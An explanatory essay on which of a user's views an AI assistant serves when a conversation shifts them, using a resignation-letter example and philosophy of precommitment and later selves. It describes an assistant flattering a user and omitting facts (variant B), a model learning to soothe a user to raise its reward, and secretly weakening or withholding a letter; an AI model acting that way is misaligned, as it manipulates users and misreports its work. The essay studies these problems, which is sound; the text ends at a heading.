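# When a conversation with an AI changes what a user wants: which views should the AI serve?

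## How a conversation can leave an AI with two versions of its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs built on large language models. People use them for code, homework and decisions about their own lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, analysed a random sample of a million conversations. In about 6% of them, the user wanted advice on what to do next. Roughly a quarter of those were about work and careers, and the questions included whether to take a job and whether to move to the other side of the world.

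An assistant that helps someone make a decision may also change what that person wants out of the decision. Research on alignment, which tries to fit AI systems to people's wishes, has mostly treated those wishes as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a story about Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant could follow either instruction, and either choice could be called loyal to Alice. But the assistant itself may have soothed her worries about her health, because it learned in training that soothing her makes her more satisfied.

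People often change their minds without any machine's help. But when the assistant partly caused the change, it can't simply treat the user's new wish as if it had formed independently of the assistant's influence.

### Ines and the resignation letter

Ines lives a short drive from her parents and plans to stay there. A firm abroad has offered her a better-paid job. One evening she talks the offer through with an AI assistant for an hour, then asks it to write her resignation letter.

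Ines's earlier view is what she wanted before the conversation, and her later view is what she wants after it. The assistant has evidence of both and helped shape the later one. Whether that is a problem depends largely on how the conversation went.

In variant A, Ines pastes in the contract and the assistant points out a clause she had missed, which allows her to work from her home town for ten days a month. Her current job, with its weekend shifts, leaves her about two days a month with her parents. She checks the clause, works out that she would see more of them if she left her job, and decides to leave.

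In variant B, the assistant tells her that someone of her talent shouldn't hesitate. Everything it reports about the job is true, but it dwells on salary and promotion and leaves out the rents, the long journey home and the difficulty of getting her old post back. She moves, and a year later she is content and has no regrets.

Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with people or praising them more than the facts warrant. For example, a model might agree that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan is the right call. Using an automated grader, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where users sought guidance from Claude, and in 18% of those where the user pushed back against Claude's first answer. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell from a transcript whether the flattery changed the user's mind.

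In variant C, Ines has come home from a double shift. The assistant is fair and accurate throughout. The job abroad sounds like rest to her, and by eleven at night she wants it badly. By the next afternoon, after some sleep, she no longer wants it.

Variant C can occur without an assistant. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six pairs in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to an identical pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, even though nobody had argued with them in between. Answers changed more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some participants also came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over the sessions. That could be fatigue or people finding out what they think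 matters, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone.

The assistant is in much the same position with Ines. Her request for the letter may be word for word the same in all three variants.

### Beliefs, preferences and values

A belief is something Ines takes to be true, such as how often she could get home. A preference ranks one option above another, such as this job over that one. A value is something she treats as important for its own sake and uses to settle conflicts between her preferences, as she does with closeness to her parents. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their values and other reasons. A ranking alone leaves out why someone holds it, which makes it hard to predict what they would choose in a new situation.

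In variant A, Ines's preference changed because a belief changed, while her values stayed the same. Both before and after the hour, she cared about time with her parents and decided on that basis. This makes A the easy case. If she had read the clause a week earlier, she would have wanted to leave a week earlier, so an assistant that writes the letter doesn't wrong the Ines who meant to stay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a modification of standard methods that covers such cases, in which the system aims at what the person would prefer with better information instead of the preference she stated. This only works if the new information is true and accounts for the whole change. If the assistant had found the clause but also talked down the importance of parents, the case would no longer be easy.

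In variant C, Ines is tired and wants relief. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts what people want into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their sense of who they are, and values. States such as hunger and arousal change what people find desirable in the moment, and people regularly choose present comfort over plans they made in advance. Ines may have learned nothing new and may care about her parents exactly as before, but for one evening her short-term wants outweigh the other layers.

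B is harder to classify. Ines's beliefs are true but one-sided, and that alone might explain her new preference. Or she may have come to think that ambition matters more than family, which would be a change of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when values change through drift, an act of will or some personal transformation, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. So there may be no fact that shows Ines was mistaken, either at eight o'clock or at nine.

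One could try to find out by giving her the facts that the assistant left out. If she then wanted to stay, the conversation had mostly distorted her beliefs. If the facts made no difference to her, her values had probably changed too. But giving her the facts takes another conversation, which can also influence what she wants. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the way a question is asked partly determines the answer. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the odds were identical.

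### What it means to serve a view

An assistant can serve a view by giving advice in line with it, keeping it in memory, acting on an instruction, or learning from a rating. Which view it should serve may depend on which of these it is doing.

An AI giving advice has to decide what to bring up and how hard to press. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, lists what a helpful reply should attend to: the person's immediate desires, the goals behind them, unstated standards, the right to make decisions within one's own life, and long-term wellbeing. For Ines, these may conflict by the end of the hour. Her immediate desire is the letter, but her underlying goal may still be a life near her parents. The document also says that if Claude dislikes the way a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should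 then try to fix it the user's way. A programmer can usually undo a bad fix, but a resignation is harder to undo.

With memory, an AI can keep serving a view for weeks or months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of memory for a five-day trial with 992 people who sought relationship advice. In one, the assistant received a summary of the person's earlier sessions before each new one, and the summary grew each day. In the other, the assistant used a profile that a model had written from the person's answers to a questionnaire. Either kind could preserve an outdated description of Ines.

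Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested for that fault in *HorizonBench*, using simulated users with six months of generated conversation each. One user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct answers after she becomes a chief executive, though she never announces the change. The model must pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which matches her old preference. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong, all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Two of the newest models improved by 11 to 22 points when one added sentence stated the change, so much of the difficulty lay in inferring it. The test covers only this kind of error. A memory system that stored variant C's evening among Ines's settled plans would make the opposite mistake, and would keep suggesting flats abroad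 even though she had decided to stay.

Ines can delete a draft letter in the morning, but assistants increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks for people, and one with access to her email could send the letter that night. Once sent, the resignation binds her even if, as in variant C, she wakes up not wanting to resign. In variant B, she makes friends and forms habits abroad, so when she reports being content a year later, the move has partly shaped the person judging it. Holding back isn't always safer, because if the offer lapses on Friday, an assistant that stalls until Monday has also done something she can't undo.

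People do not seem to supply the caution themselves. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's model GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of that group said they had followed its advice. The rate did not detectably fall as the stakes rose, with stakes measured by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advised action was. These results are self-reported, and 59.5% of a comparison group who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice, so some people were presumably going to act anyway. Still, the finding gives an assistant little reason to assume that a user will discount its advice because the step is a large one.

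### How developers train assistants on human ratings

Ratings serve a view less directly, because they affect how the assistant treats people in future conversations. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The resulting model can continue a letter, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. To make it more helpful, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads a request with two candidate replies and marks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score.

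They fit these numbers so that the gap between two of them predicts the raters' choice. In the usual formula, if the first reply scores r₁ and the second r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two replies have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. The assistant then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores as the training signal, adjusting the assistant so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

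The rater is often a hired stranger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such raters usually judge something narrower than what they would want for themselves, such as how well a reply follows the instructions or whether it is harmless. A stranger rating the reply to Ines would look for a courteous letter with the right notice period, and would judge neither of her views. The rater can also be another AI model. To reduce flattery, Anthropic created artificial requests for relationship advice, had Claude write two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the replies fitted the constitution.

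Developers can also collect ratings from users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. For Ines, the timing of the rating matters a great deal. At the end of the hour she might well press thumbs up in all three variants. In variant C she would take it back by the next afternoon, while in variant B she would still approve after a year. If developers had asked her before the hour what good help would look like, they would have recorded her earlier view. Carroll and colleagues, who built a formal model of changing preferences, interpret one common two-step procedure as serving that earlier view. In their reading, developers learn what a person wants at the start, then train the system to deliver it however the person changes afterwards.

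### Six answers

Writers on the question have proposed six main things that the assistant might do for Ines.

- It could serve her earlier view, the one that she held before it had any influence on her.
- It could serve her later view and take the woman who is asking for the letter at her word.
- It could weigh both, giving each version of her some say in the decision.
- It could serve what she would endorse on reflection, meaning what she would approve of after considering it with care and with the relevant facts in front of her.
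- It could judge how the change came about, and discount the later view if it came from manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning.
- It could settle the matter with her, by telling her that her view has shifted during the conversation and working out together which one to act on.

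## The case for serving the earlier view

When Ines opened the conversation, she planned to stay near her parents. According to the first of the six answers, that plan should still guide the assistant even after she asks for the letter, mainly because the assistant did not influence it.

Suppose the assistant judged its success by whether Ines approved of the result afterwards. It could then succeed either by helping her get what she wanted or by changing what she wanted to match what she got, and her approval would not show which it had done. Her earlier view is a better check because she held it before the assistant had written anything.

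A similar problem arises with nudges, which steer people towards an option but leave them free to choose another, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, defend nudges as helping people choose what is best "as judged by themselves". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's objection that, if the decision may change the person, the later self's judgement is not enough to justify the nudge, because the nudge helped to produce that judgement. Pettigrew proposes weighing the values a person holds at different times, rather than letting either the earlier or the later self decide alone.

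Strictly, independence from the assistant is a reason to serve what Ines would want at nine o'clock if the assistant had done nothing, which researchers call the inaction baseline. That may differ from what she wanted at eight, because in an hour alone with the contract she might have found the clause about working from home herself. Her earlier view is a good stand-in for the baseline only if little else would have changed her mind.

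Another, weaker reason is that Ines meant to stay when she asked for help, and the assistant could treat that intention as part of her request. But she asked to talk an offer through, and a person who does that accepts that she may change her mind. The reason would be stronger if she had asked for a polite way to decline the offer and ended up with a resignation letter.

People also sometimes bind their later selves on purpose, and expect others to help.

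### Ulysses and precommitment

In the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they row on. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, used the story in 1979 to analyse precommitment, or self-binding. Verbeek (2007) sets out Elster's definition in *Rational Self-Commitment*. A person commits herself if she acts now to remove at least one of the options she would otherwise have later, without adding any. Binding herself must also be easier and less burdensome than taking the preferred course later without it. For Ulysses, the rope removes the option of going to the Sirens and leaves only sailing past. Elster thinks Ulysses needs the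 rope because, on Elster's account, to prefer something just is to choose it when offered the choice, so a resolution won't stop Ulysses from going to the Sirens once he prefers to.

Having more options is usually better, so people need a reason to give any up. Elster's later chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) gives several: people want to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and the risk that a plan will no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it or avoid learning that it exists. Delay is the most useful of these for an AI assistant, which can write a letter tonight and suggest that the user send it tomorrow.

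Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision made to forestall hot ones. On that view, the sailors should follow Ulysses's earlier order because he was calm when he gave it. Giving the order before he changed his mind would not have been enough, and neither would foreseeing the change. Verbeek shows the second point with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but expects, from watching older boys, to seek girls out himself one day. Mark has no reason to bind himself against this, because what is good for him will have changed by the time he is 16 and he has no grounds for distrusting his judgement at that age.

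### Parfit's Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Parfit (1973) gives a version of the story without temptation. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoking it, and he asks her to promise that she never will. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

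Most people believe that someone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him, whatever those promises said. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares this to the case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then tells them to retreat, they should. Parfit allows exceptions where addiction, extreme stress or extraordinary temptation clouds a person's judgement, and he counts Ulysses among them. But nothing clouds the older Russian's judgement, so it seems he can release his wife from her promise.

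She can still consider herself bound if she thinks she made the promise to somebody else. Parfit defends a view of identity on which a person's survival consists largely in connections of memory, intention and character, which come in degrees. When these connections have weakened enough, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may feel that the young man she married no longer exists and so can't release her from the promise.

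So the earlier self keeps its authority over a clear-headed later one only if we treat them almost as two people. But then it is unclear why a man who no longer exists should control the affairs of one who does. Ines isn't close to being two people anyway, since at nine o'clock she remembers eight o'clock and her character is much the same. The assistant, unlike the wife, also never promised her anything.

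### Dworkin on advance directives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of an earlier self while insisting that the earlier and later selves are the same person. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he considers a man who, while competent, signs a living will refusing expensive life-prolonging treatment if he becomes permanently demented. Years later the man has dementia and pleads to live.

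Whether the document should hold depends on why we respect people's choices. Dworkin thinks we respect them because autonomy lets a person shape a whole life by his own values. How he is treated in dementia is part of that life, so he can settle it in advance. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. Another answer is that people usually know their own interests best. This gives a living will little weight, since nobody is an expert on circumstances he has never been in. Dworkin rejects this answer because we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking.

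Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions and who signs a document refusing one even if he later begs for it. In one version, he begs in his right mind because he finds that he wants to live. In another, the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him. Dworkin would give the blood to the first man, because he was still able to change his mind, and withhold it from the second. Regret can't explain the difference, since both men would be appalled afterwards to have received the blood.

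Dworkin's view conflicts with that of Parfit, who thinks extraordinary temptation can stop a plea from cancelling an earlier commitment. Dworkin thinks giving in to temptation can itself be an exercise of autonomy, as long as the person keeps the general capacity to run his life. If the man at the mast has that capacity, it is not obvious that the sailors should ignore his plea.

Dworkin accepts that his view has harsh results. He argues that autonomy requires refusing the demented patient's plea, though there may be other reasons to grant it, such as humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes Rebecca Dresser's 1986 objection that decisions made now can only affect the patient's present and future. Dworkin's later work offers an answer by separating experiential interests, such as enjoyment, from critical interests in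 seeing the things one cares about happen. For example, if a sailor cares that his wooden boat survives, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Agnieszka Jaworska would let the patient's current interests prevail as long as the patient can still value anything, such as her family ties.

Ines is well above any of these thresholds, and Dworkin sets two limits that exclude her. First, a competent person who changes their mind cancels their earlier decision. Second, the person must have actually made a decision with the present circumstances in mind. It isn't enough that refusing treatment, or staying near their parents, would fit better with how they have lived so far.

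### What remains without an instruction

Ulysses foresaw the change and gave an order about it, while Ines did neither. Alice, in the story by Carroll and colleagues, is closer to Ulysses because she told her assistant in advance to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. But Dworkin's argument suggests that even she could cancel that instruction while in her right mind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives, when a patient has left no instructions, the orthodox view is that a surrogate should try to work out what the patient would have decided, and fall back on the patient's best interests if there is too little to go on. But surrogates step in only when patients can't make their own decisions, and Ines can. If the assistant replaced her request with its guess about what she would have said at eight o'clock, it would be treating her as if she couldn't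 decide for herself.

Verbeek's version of the Ulysses story is more useful. His Ulysses is an office worker walking home to Penelope past a bar called the Sirens. He expects that his friends will call him in and that he will want to join them, so he decides beforehand to wave and walk on, with no rope to hold him. Drawing on Michael Bratman's theory of planning, Verbeek argues that the decision itself gives him a reason to keep walking. People have limited time and information and make mistakes at the last minute, so they settle some questions early. Plans help with this only if people don't reopen them without new information.

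Ines's plan to stay near her parents can work in the same way, even though she never told anyone to hold her to it. Verbeek is concerned with what is rational for the planner, and applying that to an assistant takes a further step. But if Ines has reason not to reopen her plan without new information, the assistant has some reason to ask what is new before it helps her abandon it. It also has reason to be wary of its own influence, whether or not she warned it. Neither reason entitles it to ignore her as the sailors ignored Ulysses.

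### Learning, growth and a default the user can overturn

An assistant that always served earlier views would hold people to their mistakes. If someone changed her mind because she had learned something, it would treat the change as a lapse. Researchers call this lock-in, and it also arises in formal models of AI systems trained on a person's initial preferences. It can happen on a small scale, as when models tested on *HorizonBench* relied on a user's outdated preference.

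The objection is more serious when the change is moral growth. Suppose Parfit's nobleman had started out despising the peasants, made his wife promise never to let him give them anything, and become a socialist at forty. Few people would want her to keep that promise. Some of the sympathy for the young man in Parfit's version probably comes from approving of his ideals, but an assistant that served earlier views because they came first would also have to serve the young man who despised the peasants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on transformative experience also cites Farbod Akhlaghi's argument that we have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose experiences that will show them who they will become. Moving abroad may be such an experience for Ines.

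Defenders can reply that the earlier view need only be a default, which Ines can overturn. Whether this works depends on how hard the default is to overturn. If she only has to ask twice, the assistant is doing little more than following her current wishes, but if she has to convince it that she is right, it is acting as her guardian. It seems better to make the default harder to overturn when the stakes are higher. The assistant could draft her resignation at once, but remind her of her plan and perhaps wait a night before sending it.

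Her confirmation also has to be informative. An assistant that persuaded her in an hour could probably get her to confirm in a minute. It would learn more from a yes she gave after a night away from the screen or a talk with her parents.

### Who shaped the earlier view

Her parents may have brought her up to think that good daughters stay close, and her friends and employer have influenced her too. If influence by others disqualified a view, it would disqualify her earlier view as well as her later one.

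The argument from independence requires only that the assistant didn't influence the earlier view, even if other people did, because the assistant's conduct is what's in question. A referee who has bet on a match shouldn't rule on a disputed goal, even if the other officials grew up supporting one of the teams. Dworkin's account also allows for values that have a history, since it concerns whether a person directs her life by values she has recognised and chosen. An ordinary upbringing therefore does little to weaken the case for serving the earlier view. Threats or guilt would weaken it more, since an assistant that defended a plan Ines's parents had forced on her would be helping them impose it.

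Her past conversations with the assistant pose a harder problem. If she has talked to it every week for two years, it has also partly shaped the view she held at eight o'clock. The last view it didn't influence may be two years old and badly out of date.

Some earlier views were never very settled. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people sometimes gave a different answer when asked the same question again, even though no one had argued with them. The AI has less reason to serve an opinion Ines formed on the way home than a plan she has lived by for years.

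### Applying the position to Ines

In variant A, the default stops applying at once because the clause is new information, Ines can check it in the contract, and it bears directly on why she wanted to stay. If the assistant held her to her earlier preference for staying, it would work against the value behind that preference.

The position makes the most difference in variant B. Ines learns something new there too, about salary and promotion, so asking whether she has new information would not reveal the problem. The argument from independence does, because the assistant chose which facts she saw and flattered her. Before writing the letter, it should remind her of her plan, tell her the facts it left out, and suggest that she sleep on it. If she still wants to go, it should write the letter. An assistant that has just spent an hour flattering her is unlikely to recognize that it should take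 these steps, so its developers would have to make them routine.

In variant B, the earlier view has little claim after a year. She has had time to reconsider, and it would be absurd for the assistant to keep urging her to return home for the sake of a plan she has given up. Her contentment doesn't prove that the conversation was fair, though, since the move helped to make her content.

Variant C seems closest to the case of Ulysses at the mast, because exhaustion largely explains why Ines wants to resign. But a double shift impairs judgment far less than the Sirens did, and Ines left no orders. Dworkin's reasoning suggests letting her resign if she insists, even if it is obvious that she will regret it. Parfit's exception for extreme stress would at most keep a promise in force, and the assistant never made one. The assistant can write the letter that night and suggest sending it the next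 day, by which time she no longer wants to. Waiting does her very little harm unless the offer expires at midnight. In that case she would lose the offer by waiting, so the assistant should tell her that and let her choose.

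## The case for serving the later view

On the opposite view, the assistant should write the letter because Ines is asking for it. She is the one who will hand in her notice, move abroad and live with the result. She has also spent an hour on the offer, and people usually understand a decision better after an hour's thought. And the assistant can check with the Ines of nine o'clock whether she really wants to resign, while the Ines of eight o'clock can no longer agree or refuse.

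An assistant that refused to help Ines because of her earlier plan would be overruling a competent adult for her own good, which is paternalism. Parfit separates what is best for someone from what others may impose on them. In judging what is best for a person, he thinks we should give equal weight to every part of their life, and no extra weight to what they want at present. But we may still think it wrong to override what they want at present, because doing so infringes their autonomy. So even a correct prediction that Ines will regret the move doesn't by itself entitle the assistant to decide for her.

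Seana Shiffrin goes further in a reply to Dworkin, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. She argues that a key point of autonomy is to let people control their own experience through their choices, and that this control deserves protection in anyone who can still choose, including many patients with dementia. Ines has a much stronger claim to that protection than they do. Admittedly, an assistant that declines to write a letter coerces her very little, since she can write it herself in five minutes. It would wrong her more if it agreed and then quietly wrote a weak letter, or held the email back without telling her.

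These reasons don't all favour the view Ines holds at nine o'clock. She will live with the result in a flat abroad next spring, and at nine o'clock she can only guess how she will feel then. In variant C she feels differently by the next morning, so concern for the person who bears the consequences also gives the assistant a reason to suggest waiting until then. She knows more at nine in variant A, but in B she has heard a slanted selection of facts, and in C she may have learned nothing. Her consent is the reason that applies most widely, but it too counts for less if the assistant left out something important.

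### Parfit on desires people have lost

Ines has given up her earlier wish, so it has a claim on the assistant only if a desire can still give someone a reason to act once it is gone. Parfit considers several kinds of lost desire. A person may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Parfit calls such desires conditional on their own persistence, and people can obviously ignore them once they have passed.

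Other desires don't depend on our continuing to have them. Parfit writes that from the age of 7 until he was 24, he wanted more than anything to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. Parfit expects most people to find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems. Carroll and colleagues later built a formal example on this case.

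In another example, Parfit imagines working and paying for fifty years to save Venice, and then ceasing to care about the city. If a rational person must give equal weight to all the desires of a lifetime, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, then with only a few years left to live, Parfit might have to keep paying until he died. Nothing he wanted in those years could outweigh fifty years of wanting to save Venice. He uses this result to argue against theories that require equal weight.

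A lost desire seems to give little reason to act because the usual reasons for fulfilling it have gone too. Writing poems would no longer satisfy Parfit, and not writing them doesn't distress him. If a desire rested on a value the person has since rejected, fulfilling it would also mean acting on what they now consider a mistake. People do feel bound by the wishes of the dead, which are also past desires, but the dead never gave theirs up. Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* concludes that Parfit's view of lost desires doesn't commit him to dismissing the wishes of the dead, but expresses some doubts about the case for that view.

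Parfit makes an exception for changes that a person regards as a corruption. He remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. Someone who thinks their judgement is declining in this way should give more weight to what they used to value. But the exception depends on the person's own present opinion, so it doesn't entitle the assistant to decide that Ines has been corrupted. The assistant could ask her whether she thinks the evening has made her care less about something that matters.

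Under Parfit's argument, views that people have yet to form also have no special authority. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and wealth in twenty years. Parfit says that if the young man thinks those future values worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. So at eight o'clock the assistant should serve Ines's plan to stay, and if she has changed her mind by nine, it should then serve her wish to go. It should not steer her towards a view at eight on the grounds that she will hold it by nine.

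### Dresser on the contented patient

Dworkin defended the authority of living wills even against a patient who pleads to live. His later example is Margo, who has advancing dementia but is sociable and plainly enjoys her life. Dworkin supposes that, while competent, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He thinks following the document would be in her best interests, however happy she is (Byers 2020, *Eudaimonia and well-being*).

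The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should sometimes disregard a patient's earlier directive to hasten her death if she can still enjoy and take part in her life. One reason is that the person who signs such a directive is badly placed to judge what her later life will be like. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser 2018) cites psychological research showing that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being. Patients often adapt to a life they would once have dreaded, and many forget the values behind their instructions. Carers who enforced those instructions could bring about the death of a contented patient for the sake of concerns she no longer has.

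Byers also describes Jennifer Hawkins's principle that something is good for a person only if it improves her experience or she values it at the time. By that standard, letting Margo die can't be good for her.

Dresser's argument concerns patients who can't make the decision themselves, and it protects their present well-being rather than a right to have whatever they ask for. Dresser would have families and doctors consider how each choice would affect the patient and reject those that would cause pain or distress. For Ines, who can decide for herself, the argument supports only the narrower claim that an assistant shouldn't enforce an old plan against a person who is living contentedly without it. The research on forecasting doesn't clearly favour her later view either, since she may exaggerate at eight how much she would miss her parents and at nine how miserable she would be in her old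 job.

### Elster's sour grapes

So far, part of the case for the later view has been that the person who holds it is content. But people may be content because they have come to want whatever they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the story to raise a problem for utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Elster takes welfare here to mean the satisfaction of wants. If someone kept the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian would see no loss, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox is indifferent because he thinks he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping him away.

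Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort, such as a Stoic's, to be satisfied with what one has. The fox in the fable is also wrong about the grapes. If he had simply stopped wanting them, he would be making no mistake, and correcting his beliefs could not restore his appetite.

Adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Someone who at thirty gives up on playing professional football and comes to love coaching hasn't obviously gone wrong. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Elster's objection to treating satisfaction as proof of a good outcome still stands, because a satisfied person may have adapted well to a bad one.

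In variant B, Ines can't easily get her old post back, so after the move, living abroad is the life most readily available to her. If she were miserable a year later, that would be good evidence that the move was a mistake. Her contentment is weaker evidence that it was right, since she might have become content with either life. Her earlier wish to stay may also have been partly a way of not minding that she couldn't work abroad, since she may have had no realistic chance of doing so before the firm wrote to her.

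*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a more extreme example from the philosopher Arneson. A happily married man could take a pill that would erase his love for his family, friends and work, and leave him wanting only to read about science. He would be more satisfied for the rest of his life, and he would have no false beliefs about it. The essay argues that if he would rather not take the pill, taking it would be worse for him, because newly created desires shouldn't outweigh the ones they replace. If he refuses, he neglects nobody's desires, since the ones the pill would have given him never exist. An assistant that aimed only at later approval would have no such reason to leave his attachments alone.

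### Harman on being glad afterwards

Even if Ines is right to be content, the move may still have been a mistake. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) begins with an ordinary way of making decisions that looks like good reasoning. A philosopher who can't decide between working on a paper and going to a film realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she works, and concludes that she should. Someone choosing between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a modest one that leaves time for family might likewise consider which they would later be glad they chose.

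Suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows she would love the child and be glad she had it, so she concludes that she should conceive now. Her argument has the same form, but its conclusion is plainly wrong. Harman also gives a more disputed example, in which parents decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to love the deaf adult he will become. Harman thinks they should choose the implant, while some deaf advocates think parents should never make that choice for a baby.

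Harman thinks the mother's later gladness is perfectly reasonable, and denies that love has warped her judgement. She may see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still not wish her child out of existence.

So the mistake must be in the step from later gladness to the present choice. Harman suggests that people who take this step rely on a principle called Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and to be no worse placed to judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, so you can treat your later self as an expert if that self is at least as well informed as you are now. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change when you come to love someone or your character changes. The mother's preference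 is reasonable because she loves a particular child. The fourteen-year-old has no such child to love, so the preference isn't yet reasonable for her, and the principle is false.

Having a baby at fourteen is unreasonable, and it isn't enough to point out that the girl would be glad either way, since she would love a different child if she waited. That would suggest that both choices are reasonable. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't explain the problem either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet if Mary had the child, she would be more intensely glad of it than she would ever be of having decided against it. An assistant that picked whichever option people would later approve of most strongly would advise Mary to have the baby.

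Harman still thinks later gladness is usually good evidence that someone chose the better option, because that is usually why people are glad. But other facts can defeat this evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone happy with terrible choices while she is making them. It may rest on misleading evidence or come from love for a particular person. Or the person who is glad may be unable to identify with who she would otherwise have become.

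### Ines after a year abroad

Which of these applies to Ines in variant B depends on when we ask. If she says at nine o'clock that she will be glad she went, her prediction rests on misleading evidence, because the assistant left out what counted against the move. A year later, she knows the missing facts from experience, so if she is still glad, the omissions no longer explain it. But by then she has friends she wouldn't otherwise have met, and she may find it hard to recognise herself in the woman who would have stayed. Her gladness can therefore be reasonable without being strong evidence that she should have gone.

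Her approval would be even weaker evidence if she had consulted the same assistant throughout the year and it had kept assuring her that she had chosen well. That case would be closer to Harman's drug, because the same influence would have produced both her choice and her approval of it.

### The defender's reply

A defender can accept these arguments and still count later approval unless there is specific evidence of manipulation. This fits Harman's account, in which gladness is good evidence until something defeats it. It also fits how people treat their friends. When a friend says she is moving abroad, we don't usually ask her to prove that she reached the decision properly. An assistant that demanded such proof from everyone who changed their mind would be the kind of guardian that the argument against paternalism was meant to rule out.

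But suppose Ines asks for the same letter in variants A and B, and a year later is equally content in both. The defender would accept her approval in variant A and question it in variant B. Her approval comes after the conversation in both cases, and she feels the same about the result, so the defender is judging her later view by how she came to want to leave. The defender's disagreement with people who openly judge later views this way is mainly about who has to prove what.

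The presumption also doesn't help in variant C. Nobody manipulated Ines, so her wish to resign would count in full at eleven that night, even though it is gone by the next afternoon. In variant B, an outsider might struggle to find evidence that the assistant had swayed her. The assistant is better placed to find it, at least if it compares the transcript with what it could have told her about the job. It can tell her what it left out without first establishing whether the flattery changed her mind.

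## Transformative experience and the case for weighing both selves

Even if the assistant told Ines everything it had left out, she might not know enough to choose. She has never lived abroad, and doing so may change what she cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual way of making decisions fails for choices like this.

### Paul's argument

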